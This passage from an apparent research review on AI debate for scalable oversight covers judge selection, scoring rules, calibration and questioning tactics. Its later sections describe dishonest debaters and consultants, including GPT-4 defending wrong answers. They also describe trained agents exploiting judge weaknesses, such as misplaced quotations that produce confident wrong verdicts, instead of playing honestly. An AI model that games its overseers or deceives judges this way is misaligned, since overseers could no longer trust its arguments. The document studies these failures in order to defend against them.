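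The evidence for fine-tuning still comes from a narrow range of material. Radhakrishnan, Khan's team and Arnesen's team all used QuALITY, and the last two used the same debates among Michael's 19 participants. MMLU-Pro and the four datasets used by Lang's team add exam questions and short classification tasks. None of these teams fine-tuned a judge on debates about long computer programs, scientific papers or disputed public claims, where it would have to weigh much more material and the correct label would often be in doubt.

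## Selecting, training and rewarding human judges

Experimenters improve a model judge by changing its prompt or weights, but with human judges they have to decide whom to recruit, how much practice and feedback to provide, and what to reward. Rewards are hard to design because a judge who earns points for being right has a reason to overstate their confidence.

### A score that rewards honest reports

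Michael and colleagues asked their judges for the probability that each answer was correct, and scored the final report with this rule:

score = log2(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate)

The first term is 0 if the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, −1 at 50% and −2 at 25%. No score can be above zero, so judges try to lose as little as possible.

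Suppose a judge believes that answer A has an 80% chance of being correct. The table shows the judge's expected score for five different reports, leaving out the deduction for extra rounds. The expected score is 0.8 times the score if A is correct plus 0.2 times the score if B is correct.

| Probability reported for A | Score if A is correct | Score if B is correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
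| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

A judge who believes A is 80% likely to be correct gets the best expected score by reporting 80%. Reporting 95% would gain 0.25 points if A is correct but lose 2 points if B is, which lowers the expected score because the judge believes A is only four times as likely as B.

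The same holds for any belief. If the judge believes A has probability q and reports p, the expected score is:

q × log2(p) + (1 − q) × log2(1 − p)

This is highest where q/p equals (1 − q)/(1 − p), which happens only when p equals q. A rule with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Michael and colleagues prove that the property holds by showing that the expected loss from a dishonest report equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

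The scoring rule applied only to the judge's final probabilities. Debaters also saw the judge's probabilities after each earlier round, so a judge could have exaggerated their doubts to make a debater work harder. The team notes that the rule would also be proper for those rounds, but they did not score them, so judges earned nothing directly for reporting honestly before the end.

### The price of another round

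Without a penalty for extra rounds, a judge could keep a debate going until the debaters had revealed most of the story, which would remove the information gap the experiment depends on. Michael's team set the penalty at 0.05 after pilot debates, reasoning that judges would still have enough incentive to continue.

A judge who is 90% sure of an answer and reports that confidence honestly has an expected score of −0.47. At 92%, the expected score is −0.40. This gain of 0.07 is more than the penalty for an extra round, so the round is worth taking. A rise to 91% would add only 0.03, which is less than the penalty. A judge who starts at 50% would have to reach about 63% to justify the round, because small shifts away from even odds add little to the expected score.

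This reasoning overstates the benefit of continuing because it assumes that the next round will raise the judge's confidence. A judge who expected that should already be more confident, and a round can also lower confidence. Suppose a judge at 90% sees a two-thirds chance that the next round will raise their confidence to 95% and a one-third chance that it will lower it to 80%. The expected confidence is still 90%, and the expected score improves by only 0.04, so this judge should stop.

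Michael and colleagues found that judges often ended debates too early, and suspect this was because judging another round took time and effort, which they had not allowed for. As the example shows, the charge for another round may sometimes have been enough by itself to make stopping the better choice.

### Scores below a coin toss

A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops immediately scores −1. Judges did slightly better in debates between people, averaging −0.89. They did worse in the other three settings, averaging −1.16 in consultancies with GPT-4, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.24 in consultancies with people.

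These scores are surprisingly low for judges who picked the correct answer 74% to 80% of the time. Sessions in these three settings lasted about four rounds, so the penalty for rounds lowered scores by roughly 0.2 points, but the averages would have been close to −1 even without it.

Confident mistakes probably explain most of the rest. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence averages −0.83 before the deduction. A judge with the same accuracy who always reports 95% averages −1.18. The second judge would mislead anyone who relied on their stated confidence, which accuracy alone does not show.

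### What judges were paid

The scores had no effect on anyone's wages. Michael's team paid judges by the hour, ranked them on a leaderboard by average score, and asked them to make that average as high as possible. If the effort of judging made them stop early, the reason was probably boredom or fatigue, since they were paid for any extra time.

Ranking judges also changes their incentives slightly. Honest reporting gives a judge the best average score, but a judge who is far behind and cares only about finishing first may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities. The log score heavily penalizes such gambles when they are wrong, and the researchers do not report seeing any.

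The table compares the four main experiments with human judges.

| Experiment | Who judged | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 New York University employees, including 12 student debaters and six members of the research team | Hourly wage, whatever the score |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 crowdworkers, chosen from 30 | $35 an hour, including training |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, chosen from 650 who completed a survey | About $16 an hour for the survey |
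| Carro and colleagues | 507 people, kept from about 690 | Averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour in different conditions, with some bonuses |

None of these experiments randomised pay, so they cannot show whether paying more, or paying for accuracy, produces better verdicts.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges in the main debate condition earned an average of £16.93 an hour, compared with £11.48 in consultancy. The team adjusted payments during the study as it revised its estimates of how long each task took, and to encourage people to turn up on time for group sessions. Better pay may have made the debate judges more careful, but if each task carried a fixed fee, their higher hourly average might only mean that they finished faster. Because pay differed along with the protocol, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

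A direct test of bonuses would randomly assign judges to a flat wage or to a wage plus a bonus based on their score, under both debate and consultancy. Bonuses might help judges more in consultancy than in debate, because they might lead a judge to question a dishonest consultant for longer, whereas a debate judge can leave some of the questioning to the opposing debater.

### Whether people understand the rule

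A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if judges understand how to maximise their score. During training, Khan and colleagues showed judges a quadratic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalises the square of the gap between the reported probability and the truth. Judges found it confusing, and many concluded that they should always report the highest possible confidence.

A quadratic scoring rule may do little to discourage overconfidence. A judge who is 80% sure and says so has an expected penalty of 0.16, and reporting 100% raises it only to 0.20. The judge who reports 100% also gets a perfect score four times out of five, so someone learning from their own results could easily conclude that reporting certainty is the better strategy. A logarithmic rule punishes this much more severely, since a report of 100% for the wrong answer scores minus infinity.

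Khan's team stopped showing judges the score and told them to aim for well-calibrated confidence. Each judge also spent one to two hours, paid at the usual hourly rate, playing an online calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

Michael's team tried to make the score easier to understand. As a judge adjusted the probabilities, a bar graph showed, for each answer, the final score they would receive if it were correct. A judge about to report 95% could see that they would lose more than four points if they were wrong. The team did not compare judges with and without the graph, so its effect is unknown.

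Evidence from experimental economics gives some reason to doubt that such displays help. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested the binarized scoring rule, under which a person's report determines their chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, honest reporting is then the best strategy, even for people who dislike risk. But participants reported their beliefs less truthfully when they had information about the incentives, and their false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the payoffs, most did not pick the theoretically best one.

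Khan's judges made the opposite mistake and moved towards certainty. The rules, tasks and stakes differed, so the two results do not conflict, but together they suggest that experimenters cannot predict the direction of the error from the formula. Telling judges that honest reports serve them best, without showing them the payoffs, may work better than a detailed explanation. Experimenters could easily check this by giving judges a few practice questions with known odds, such as draws from a bag of coloured balls, and seeing whether they report those odds.

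### Choosing judges without using the answers

Khan and colleagues avoided selecting judges by how many answers they got right, because they were studying how to supervise models on questions nobody can answer yet. Developers in that situation would have no correct answers to check judges against.

The researchers recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that relies on referrals and vets workers for general reasoning skill. After a week of training, each worker judged 24 hard questions without learning the correct answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. Many of those removed failed both tests, and 21 judges remained.

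When the team checked accuracy afterwards, the workers ranked in much the same order as they had by agreement. This is encouraging, but agreement can stand in for accuracy only when most judges are usually right. If a question misleads most judges, a judge who answers it correctly will look unreliable. Some disagreement also came from the material itself, because judges of the same question read separately generated transcripts and, in consultancy, could meet consultants arguing for opposite answers.

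Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find judges with the beliefs they needed. They shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, and used 68 of them. The survey cost $1,973 including platform fees, or about $29 for each judge used.

All 68 judges started with consultancies. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average, and they had already practised on consultancies. Both differences could have contributed to debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy.

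Initial accuracy was similar under both protocols, so the debate judges did not know much more about the disease. But the researchers had selected them for engagement, which would mainly affect how well they used the arguments. Comparing the debates only with consultancies the same 51 people had judged would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only once, so most of the selection happened afterwards. Participants answered a question about an uncontroversial detail of the topic they had just read about. The team excluded anyone who answered incorrectly or finished suspiciously fast, and removed others at random to balance the number of participants with true and false beliefs. The results leave out about a quarter of the people recruited. The reported accuracy is therefore for people who paid at least some attention,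 and a developer who used crowdworkers without such checks should expect lower accuracy.

The judges in Michael's experiment were the least typical. The student debaters all had at least a year of competitive experience, one other participant had studied Jewish legal argument for six years, and the six researchers knew the purpose of the study. Participants also took turns as debaters, so they had defended false answers themselves. The judges' 84% accuracy in debates between people is better evidence of what practised judges can do than of how an ordinary rater would perform.

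### Practice, feedback and shared tactics

Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer as soon as a debate ended. The judge then explained in writing why they had been right or wrong, and rated the evidence, the clarity of each side and the soundness of their own reasoning. The debaters rated the judge's reasoning too.

The team also held group sessions to discuss debates that had gone wrong, once everyone had finished with the story concerned. Most of the discussion was about consultancy and GPT-4, because participants already had plenty of practice with debates between people. Judges exchanged tactics such as these:

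- Present the consultant with a plausible case for the other answer and ask for evidence against it.
- Ask for the text around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant has not mentioned.
- Don't trust a consultant just because they answer politely and in detail.
- Ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, since it may give away the correct answer while arguing for the wrong one.

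Participants who played dishonest consultants also learned from the same sessions. They could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer, or appear cooperative when a judge grew suspicious. The training therefore improved both the judges' questioning and the consultants' deception, so its net effect on accuracy is unclear.

The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy protocol until June, so judges were more experienced when they judged consultancies. This should have favoured consultancy, unless the consultants had improved just as much. Debate's lead remained statistically significant, though only barely (p = .049), after the researchers allowed for differences between individual judges.

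Khan and colleagues gave judges feedback only during the first week. Each judged 24 questions, split equally between static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy, and saw the correct answer after each one. These questions came from the easy part of the dataset and were about articles from the magazine Slate. The main experiment used hard questions about stories, and judges never learned the answers. The researchers wanted to know whether judges could learn on easy questions with known answers and then handle harder ones without help.

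The two teams had different aims. Michael's team wanted to measure how well judges can perform once they and the debaters have adapted to each other, so it gave them continuous feedback. Withholding feedback comes closer to real supervision, where nobody could tell the judge the correct answer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may not be available when developers use debate in practice.

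Practice without feedback does not seem to have changed judges' accuracy much. Khan's judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks before the main test, and their accuracy in static debates with GPT-4 debaters varied by only six points. But the questions and debaters changed between batches, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Instructions can also affect what judges learn to reward. In the original 2018 proposal, Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael's team dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. They instead told judges to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Judges still learned to punish obvious lies heavily. This usually helped, but in 8% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and been caught. At least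 one honest debater had lied deliberately, believing it would help them win.

### Inattention

A debate published by Michael and colleagues shows how easily a judge can miss evidence. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A correctly argued that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and quoted a passage about the police finding "a cache of small arms and ammunition". The judge complained that A's evidence did not mention arms, and gave the other answer a 70% probability.

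Debater A objected, and the judge apologised in the next round: "not sure where I was mentally last week". Two rounds after the mistake, the judge gave A's answer a probability of 99%. Before any deduction for rounds, stopping at the mistake would have scored −1.74, while the final report scored −0.01. The deduction for the two additional rounds was only 0.10.

Judges' inattention contributed to 38% of wrong debate verdicts in Michael's experiment and 25% in Khan's, roughly double the shares in consultancy. Khan's judges had to explain each decision. In 4% of their wrong debate verdicts, the explanation supported the correct answer, but the judge had accidentally entered the other one.

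These percentages make inattention look more damaging than it was, because most verdicts were right. The next table shows how much accuracy would have risen if every inattentive judge had chosen correctly. This is an upper limit on the effect of inattention, since many of these verdicts had other causes too.

| Experiment and protocol | Measured accuracy | Accuracy without inattention, at most |
|---|---|---|
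| Michael and colleagues, debate | 84% | 90% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 74% | 79% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 88% | 91% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 78% | 80% |

If judges paid perfect attention, debate's lead would therefore widen by only about a point in either experiment. Inattention accounts for a larger share of mistakes in debate, but judges make fewer mistakes there overall.

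The available safeguards catch only the most careless judges. The attention check that Carro and colleagues used can identify someone who skipped the debate, but not someone who read it and missed the decisive sentence. Rahman and colleagues required judges to write at least 50 characters in response to each round, which doesn't ensure that they read carefully. A stricter test would be to include debates in which one quotation clearly settles the question, and measure how often each judge notices it.

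### Differences in skill

In Michael's experiment, the two best judges together judged 36 debates between human debaters and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Some of this is luck. If each of the two judged 18 debates, a judge of average skill would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect record, so one or two such records among 19 people would not be very surprising.

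The team also fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between judges from chance. The table below shows the approximate accuracy it implies for a typical judge and for judges one standard deviation below and above that.

| Setting | Less skilled judge | Typical judge | More skilled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
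| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

These figures are rough, based on 76 to 155 sessions per setting. The very wide range for consultancy with GPT-4 is consistent with some judges having learned how to make the model reveal that it was defending a wrong answer, while others had not.

Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. Nearly all of the extra variation in consultancy came from cases where the consultant was dishonest. A judge facing a dishonest consultant has to work out what is missing and ask for it, and some people are much better at this than others.

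The choice of judges can affect the comparison between protocols as well as overall accuracy. With human debaters and consultants, debate's estimated lead over consultancy is 11 points for typical judges. If the same people tend to be good at both tasks, the lead shrinks to about 4 points with more skilled judges and grows to about 19 with less skilled ones. Experimenters using the same debaters and questions may therefore find little benefit from debate if they recruit only excellent judges, but a large one if they hire untrained crowdworkers.

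## Eliciting and testing a judge's confidence

A verdict alone doesn't show how close the judge came to guessing. In the debate about Teena's hike, the human judge assigned a probability of 85% to the correct answer. In the consultancy about Haron Gorka, the judge assigned 55% to a wrong answer. A developer who saw these probabilities could accept the first verdict and leave the second undecided, but one who saw only the verdicts would trust them equally.

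Probabilities are also more useful than verdicts for training debaters. Suppose a better argument moves the judge from 55% to 75% in a debater's favour. The verdict is the same, so a reward based on verdicts would not change. A reward based on the probability would rise by 20 percentage points, which would train the debater to favour the better argument.

Michael and colleagues argue that calibration also matters because, on some questions, the best strategies for both debaters may produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They hope debate will "fail gracefully" in such cases, with the judge remaining unsure instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. This works only if the judge is well calibrated, so that answers given 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

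### Two measures on ten judgements

Expected calibration error sorts judgements into bins by confidence, usually ten percentage points wide. In each bin, the experimenter takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

expected calibration error = Σ (judgements in bin / all judgements) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

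The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better on both measures. The table works through ten invented judgements, eight of them correct.

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Judgements | Correct | Gap | Squared distances, added up |
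|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1 (50%) | 0.10 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 (100%) | 0.20 | 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 |
| 95% | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0.20 | 3 × 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.91 |

The expected calibration error is (2 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.20) / 10, or 0.18. The Brier score is (0.52 + 0.16 + 0.91) / 10, or 0.159. More than half of the Brier score comes from the single wrong verdict at 95% confidence. The judge's average confidence is 82%, close to its 80% accuracy, because underconfidence in the middle bin nearly cancels overconfidence in the other two.

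The two measures can disagree about which judge is better. Here are three judges who each get the same eight verdicts right.

| What the judge reports | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture in the table above | 0.18 | 0.159 |
| 80% every time | 0 | 0.160 |
| 95% for the eight correct verdicts, 55% for the two wrong ones | 0.15 | 0.063 |

The judge who always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those reports to decide which verdicts to discard. The third judge is less well calibrated but far more useful, since a confidence threshold of 60% would remove both mistakes. The Brier score reflects this because it depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

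Expected calibration error also depends on the choice of bins and is inflated in small samples. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, therefore relies mainly on two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

### Four ways to obtain a number

The simplest way to elicit a human judge's confidence is to ask for it, but the scale affects what the answer means. Michael's judges divided 100% between the two answers. Khan and colleagues allowed reports only from 5% to 95%. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues had judges choose an answer and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In Carro's experiment, 0 meant "not at all confident", so a judge who was guessing might enter 0 even though the answer they chose had a 50% chance of being right.

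A language model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "80%". It may repeat a figure that is common in its training data, and the number may not agree with the verdict. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of models comparing pairs of chatbot answers, found that in 11.6% of decisive comparisons, judges picked the answer they had scored lower.

The third method is to read confidence from token probabilities, as Arnesen's team did with the debaters' names. If a model gives the token "A" 60% and "B" 20%, the experimenter ignores all other tokens and records 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%, for A. This gives a finer scale than round percentages. But the probability measures how likely the model is to write "A", and that can be close to 100% even when A is wrong. A judge that has already written "so the answer is A" in its reasoning will almost always write "A"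 next, however doubtful the reasoning was.

Finally, an experimenter can run the same judge several times and count how often it gives each answer. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, they sampled the judge eight times per solution. If six of the eight verdicts favoured a player, that player's reward was 0.75. Repeated runs measure how consistent a judge is, but a judge that is reliably misled by a quotation will give the same wrong answer all eight times. The method also requires some randomness in the model's output. Carro's team ran its commercial models at temperature 0, which removes most of this randomness, so repeating those runs would have revealed little.

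Swapping the order of the two sides between runs can reveal doubt that repeating the same order misses. If a judge gives answer A 98% in one order and 2% in the other, it is responding to position, and the 50% average is a fair summary of its confidence. Agreement across both orders rules out this position bias but not other biases, such as favoring confident prose.

### How well calibrated were the human judges?

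People were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy in every experiment that compared them.

| Experiment | Measure | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Expected calibration error, final reports | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Expected calibration error, final reports | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Brier score | 0.231 | 0.335 |
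| Carro and colleagues | Average confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 25 points |

Khan and colleagues also found lower Brier scores in debate, and the scores varied less from judge to judge.

Some of the calibration error in Michael's figures is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated judge, with reports spread evenly over the five bins from 50% to 100%, would show an error of about 0.06 over 154 debates and 0.07 over 96 consultancies. The measured errors are larger, so the judges were miscalibrated, though by less than the raw figures.

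To get more data for each bin, Michael's team also plotted the probabilities that judges reported after every turn. In debates between people, judges were underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. In consultancies with people, they were overconfident both below and above 90%. On this larger set of reports, calibration error was lowest in the GPT-4 debates, where many reports were between 50% and 60%. Judges who rarely commit themselves can look well calibrated, like the hypothetical judge who always says 80%.

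Overconfidence worsened the judges' Brier scores in Rahman's study. Consultancy judges scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50%. Debate judges scored 0.231, but would have improved to 0.21 by reporting 70% every time, roughly their share of correct verdicts. The equivalent score for consultancy is 0.24, so the difference in accuracy explains only about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between the protocols. The rest comes from how judges assigned their confidence. These calculations treat the 0–100 ratings as probabilities. Rahman's team had also chosen the debate judges partly for their careful engagement, which may have improved their calibration.

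Rahman's judges were overconfident in both debate and consultancy, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. Among judges with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and 9.9% after a debate.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but accuracy did not improve. In debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, alongside a larger gain in accuracy. If 0 on their scale meant a coin toss, the judges were even more overconfident than the table suggests. Converting the scale to run from 50% to 100% would put confidence 26 points above accuracy in debate and 38 points above it in consultancy.

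Unlike the other groups, Khan's judges were underconfident in debate. Several things may have contributed. They had practised with a calibration game, and they could not report more than 95% confidence, so a judge who was right 99% of the time when reporting 95% would still count as underconfident. They also had the easiest time, with the highest debate accuracy of any of these groups. People who report about the same confidence whatever the difficulty will appear underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, so the underconfidence may not carry over to harder debates.

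### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

A developer can accept only verdicts in which the judge's confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to another judge or an expert. Raising the threshold should improve the accuracy of the accepted verdicts but leaves more questions undecided.

| Debates | Threshold | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy above the threshold | Share of verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
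| Khan and colleagues, static | 75% | 88% | 94% | 65% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 95% | 84% | 88% | not reported |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges of the question debated | 85% | 61.3% | 75.0% | 27.6% |

In Khan's case, 100 debates would produce about 12 wrong verdicts. Setting aside verdicts with confidence below 75% removes eight of them, but also 27 correct ones, so about 77% of the removed verdicts were right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the effort of getting a second opinion. Khan's team also found that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold, so debate's advantage did not come only from cases where judges were close to guessing.

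The other two experiments are less encouraging. Michael's judges got about one verdict in eight wrong when they were at least 95% confident. In Carro's experiment, raising the confidence threshold from 75% to 85% improved accuracy only from 74.0% to 75.0%. Raising the threshold further is unlikely to fix the remaining errors if some judges are certain of false answers.

Judges' confidence before the debate may also indicate how much they will benefit from it. Among Rahman's judges who started with less than 40% confidence, final accuracy was 76.7% in debate and 56.4% in consultancy. The gap was smaller among those who started with more than 70% confidence (70.7% against 63.4%). Carro's less confident judges also gained more from debate, by about four points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

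### Overconfidence in model judges

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts as their human judges and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the tokens "A" and "B". The model was overconfident under all four protocols, static and interactive. Letting it abstain when its confidence was low still worked better in debate than in consultancy, where its accuracy was not high even on its most confident verdicts.

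GPT-4-Turbo looked better calibrated in interactive debates. Khan's team suspects this was because it could read the human judge's messages, which often revealed the judge's thinking. If so, the improvement is weak evidence of how well the model would do alone.

The worst failures came when swapping the answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict. Khan's team reports that the model was still more than 98% confident in 25% of cases, apparently meaning a quarter of these reversals. In each of those pairs, it was nearly certain of both verdicts, though only one was right.

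In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated its own confidence after each debate, with or without a prompt that gave it a belief about the topic.

| Claude Sonnet 4's starting belief | Accuracy after debate | Average confidence after debate |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| True | 93.4% | 82.2% |
| False | 8.1% | 79.9% |

The model's confidence hardly changed between a group of verdicts that were nearly all right and a group that were nearly all wrong, so a confidence threshold could not have separated them. The model may have been playing a confident sceptic because the prompt asked for one, so the row for false beliefs is weak evidence about ordinary judging. Without a prompted belief, its average confidence was less than six points too high, but an average can hide errors that cancel out, as in the set of ten judgements.

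Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more sensibly. When it began with a false belief, the debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered its confidence from 94% to 88%, which was still far too high.

Most other measurements on newer judges come from comparisons of ordinary model responses. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and treated overconfidence as a general problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared written probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of responses. The average gap per bin between predicted and actual frequency was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When token probabilities gave response A more than an 80% chance of being better, they averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time. Written probabilities above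 80% averaged 88%, and A was better 76% of the time.

For Arnesen's fine-tuned debate judge, by contrast, token probabilities were better calibrated than written percentages. An experimenter who changes the judge therefore has to retest which method is better calibrated.

### Remedies and where they have been tried

Debate experiments have tried remedies for overconfidence in human judges, but no team tested them against a control group. Michael's judges remained overconfident above 90% despite the score display and the feedback after each debate. Khan's judges played the calibration game and were not overconfident in debate, and the game may be part of the reason. Randomly assigning half the judges to play the game would be an inexpensive way to test this.

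With a model, the experimenter can rescale its confidence afterwards. One common method converts the probability p to log-odds, multiplies by a number β, and converts the result back:

rescaled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × ln(p / (1 − p))))

If β is 0.5, a reported 98% becomes 87.5%. The experimenter chooses β using cases with known answers, and an overconfident judge needs a value below 1.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* applied a similar correction to the difference between the scores a judge gave two responses, averaged over both orders. The results were approximately calibrated for most of the judges tested. But the target was agreement with a human choice, so a rescaled 80% meant that a person would probably prefer that response, whether or not the person was right. The correction also had to be fitted separately for each judge and dataset, so a value of β chosen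 on reading comprehension might not suit debates about medicine.

Rescaling the judge's confidence with a single positive β changes neither its verdicts nor their ranking by confidence. A developer who keeps the most confident 65% of verdicts will therefore keep the same ones, with the same mistakes, before and after rescaling. The correction brings the stated confidence closer to the judge's actual accuracy, but it doesn't help the judge tell doubtful cases from clear ones.

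Cruder corrections can lose information. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) adjusted judges' scores to match human ratings, but agreement between the two changed little overall. On one summarisation dataset, agreement for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.62 to 0.54 (1 would mean identical rankings) because the adjustment turned many 5s into 4s.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) estimates a judge's confidence from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the judge reasons. A linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, is trained to predict whether the verdict is correct, with the weights adjusted to lower the Brier score. The judge needs no further training and only has to run once. Unlike rescaling, a probe can change which cases look doubtful. The probe's value for debates is unknown, because hidden states that indicate doubt about an ordinary response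 may not do so when two debaters are trying to persuade the judge.

Of these remedies, only fine-tuning has a before-and-after comparison on debates. It improved the calibration of Arnesen's judge, but the judge was still too sceptical of unfamiliar consultants. This suggests a problem with every remedy, because each one fits the judge to a particular set of cases.

### When a debater chooses the cases

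A judge's calibration depends on which debates it sees. Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence in 1,000 debates and is right in 900 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. In 100 of those debates, the dishonest side quotes a genuine passage but places it at the wrong point in the story, and the judge is right only 45 times. In the other 900 debates, the judge is right 855 times, or 95%.

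| Debates in which the judge reports 90% | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced quotation | 100 | 45% |
| All others | 900 | 95% |
| Together | 1,000 | 90% |

If a debater learns to misplace a quotation every time, all its debates will be of the first kind. The unchanged judge will still report 90% confidence but will be right 45% of the time. Allowing the judge to abstain won't help, because its confidence in these verdicts is well above any reasonable threshold. If the debater is also rewarded according to the judge's confidence, training will favour whatever produces confident mistakes.

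In a debate, the opponent may learn to point out the misplaced quotation, which would restore the judge's doubt, but how quickly this happens depends on the training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied a related game in which a prover model defends a claim in pieces and an estimator model judges how probable each piece is. The agents often learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator instead of settling on honest play.

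The existing calibration results only partly cover this danger. Khan's debaters used the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and human judges were still underconfident, so mild selection for persuasiveness did not cause overconfidence there. But a language model picked the drafts, and people respond to different arguments than a model does. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended fixed, assigned statements, so the results show how judges do on average, not against the most damaging claims a debater could find.

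A harder test would let dishonest debaters write many drafts and submit the one that makes the judge most confident in the wrong answer, while honest debaters get the same number of attempts to reply. The experimenter would then measure accuracy among the judge's most confident verdicts separately for each type of argument. In the invented example, this would show that the judge does worse than chance on misplaced quotations, even though an overall calibration plot would show no fault.

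## Judges who ask questions and decide when to stop

The judges described so far mostly just read the debate. In some experiments the judge can also question the debaters between rounds, and in a few the judge decides when the debate ends. Michael and colleagues let their human judges do both. Khan and colleagues later tested questioning separately and found that people judged just as accurately without it.

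### The judge's turn

A debate in Michael's experiment ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and the two answers, gave each answer a probability, and could add a comment.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge read the statements, reported new probabilities and wrote up to 750 characters, such as a question, a request for a quotation or an account of what was still unclear. The debaters could see all of this.
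4. The judge either ended the debate, which made those probabilities final, or accepted a small penalty for another round.
5. If the debate continued, debater A replied, and then debater B, who had read A's reply. The judge then took another turn.

Simultaneous openings forced the dishonest debater to invent a story before seeing the honest debater's opening. The debaters then took turns so that the judge could follow a single line of argument. But the judge saw neither reply until both were finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

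The team chose this protocol after trying pilot debates in which the judge said nothing and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough, so an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges were sometimes confused about something basic, and the debaters didn't know to explain it. Many of these debates ended too early, because honest debaters knew the story and overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who didn't. The team gives no accuracy figures for the pilots, so we can't tell how much the new protocol helped.

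### What judges learned to ask

Questioning is hardest in consultancy, where nobody else will bring up contrary evidence. Two of the tactics that Michael's judges shared were meant to catch a dishonest consultant. One was to ask for evidence against the other answer, which made it harder for the consultant to reply that the story contained none. The other was to ask about passages the consultant had not covered, sometimes chosen at random, which might lead them to contradict their earlier account.

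When questioning GPT-4, judges used blunter methods. They asked for bulleted lists to get more information into each reply, or threatened to vote against the model unless it answered only in quotations. They treated quotations that had little to do with the surrounding argument as a sign of dishonesty. If the replies still revealed little, judges were advised to stop and report low confidence.

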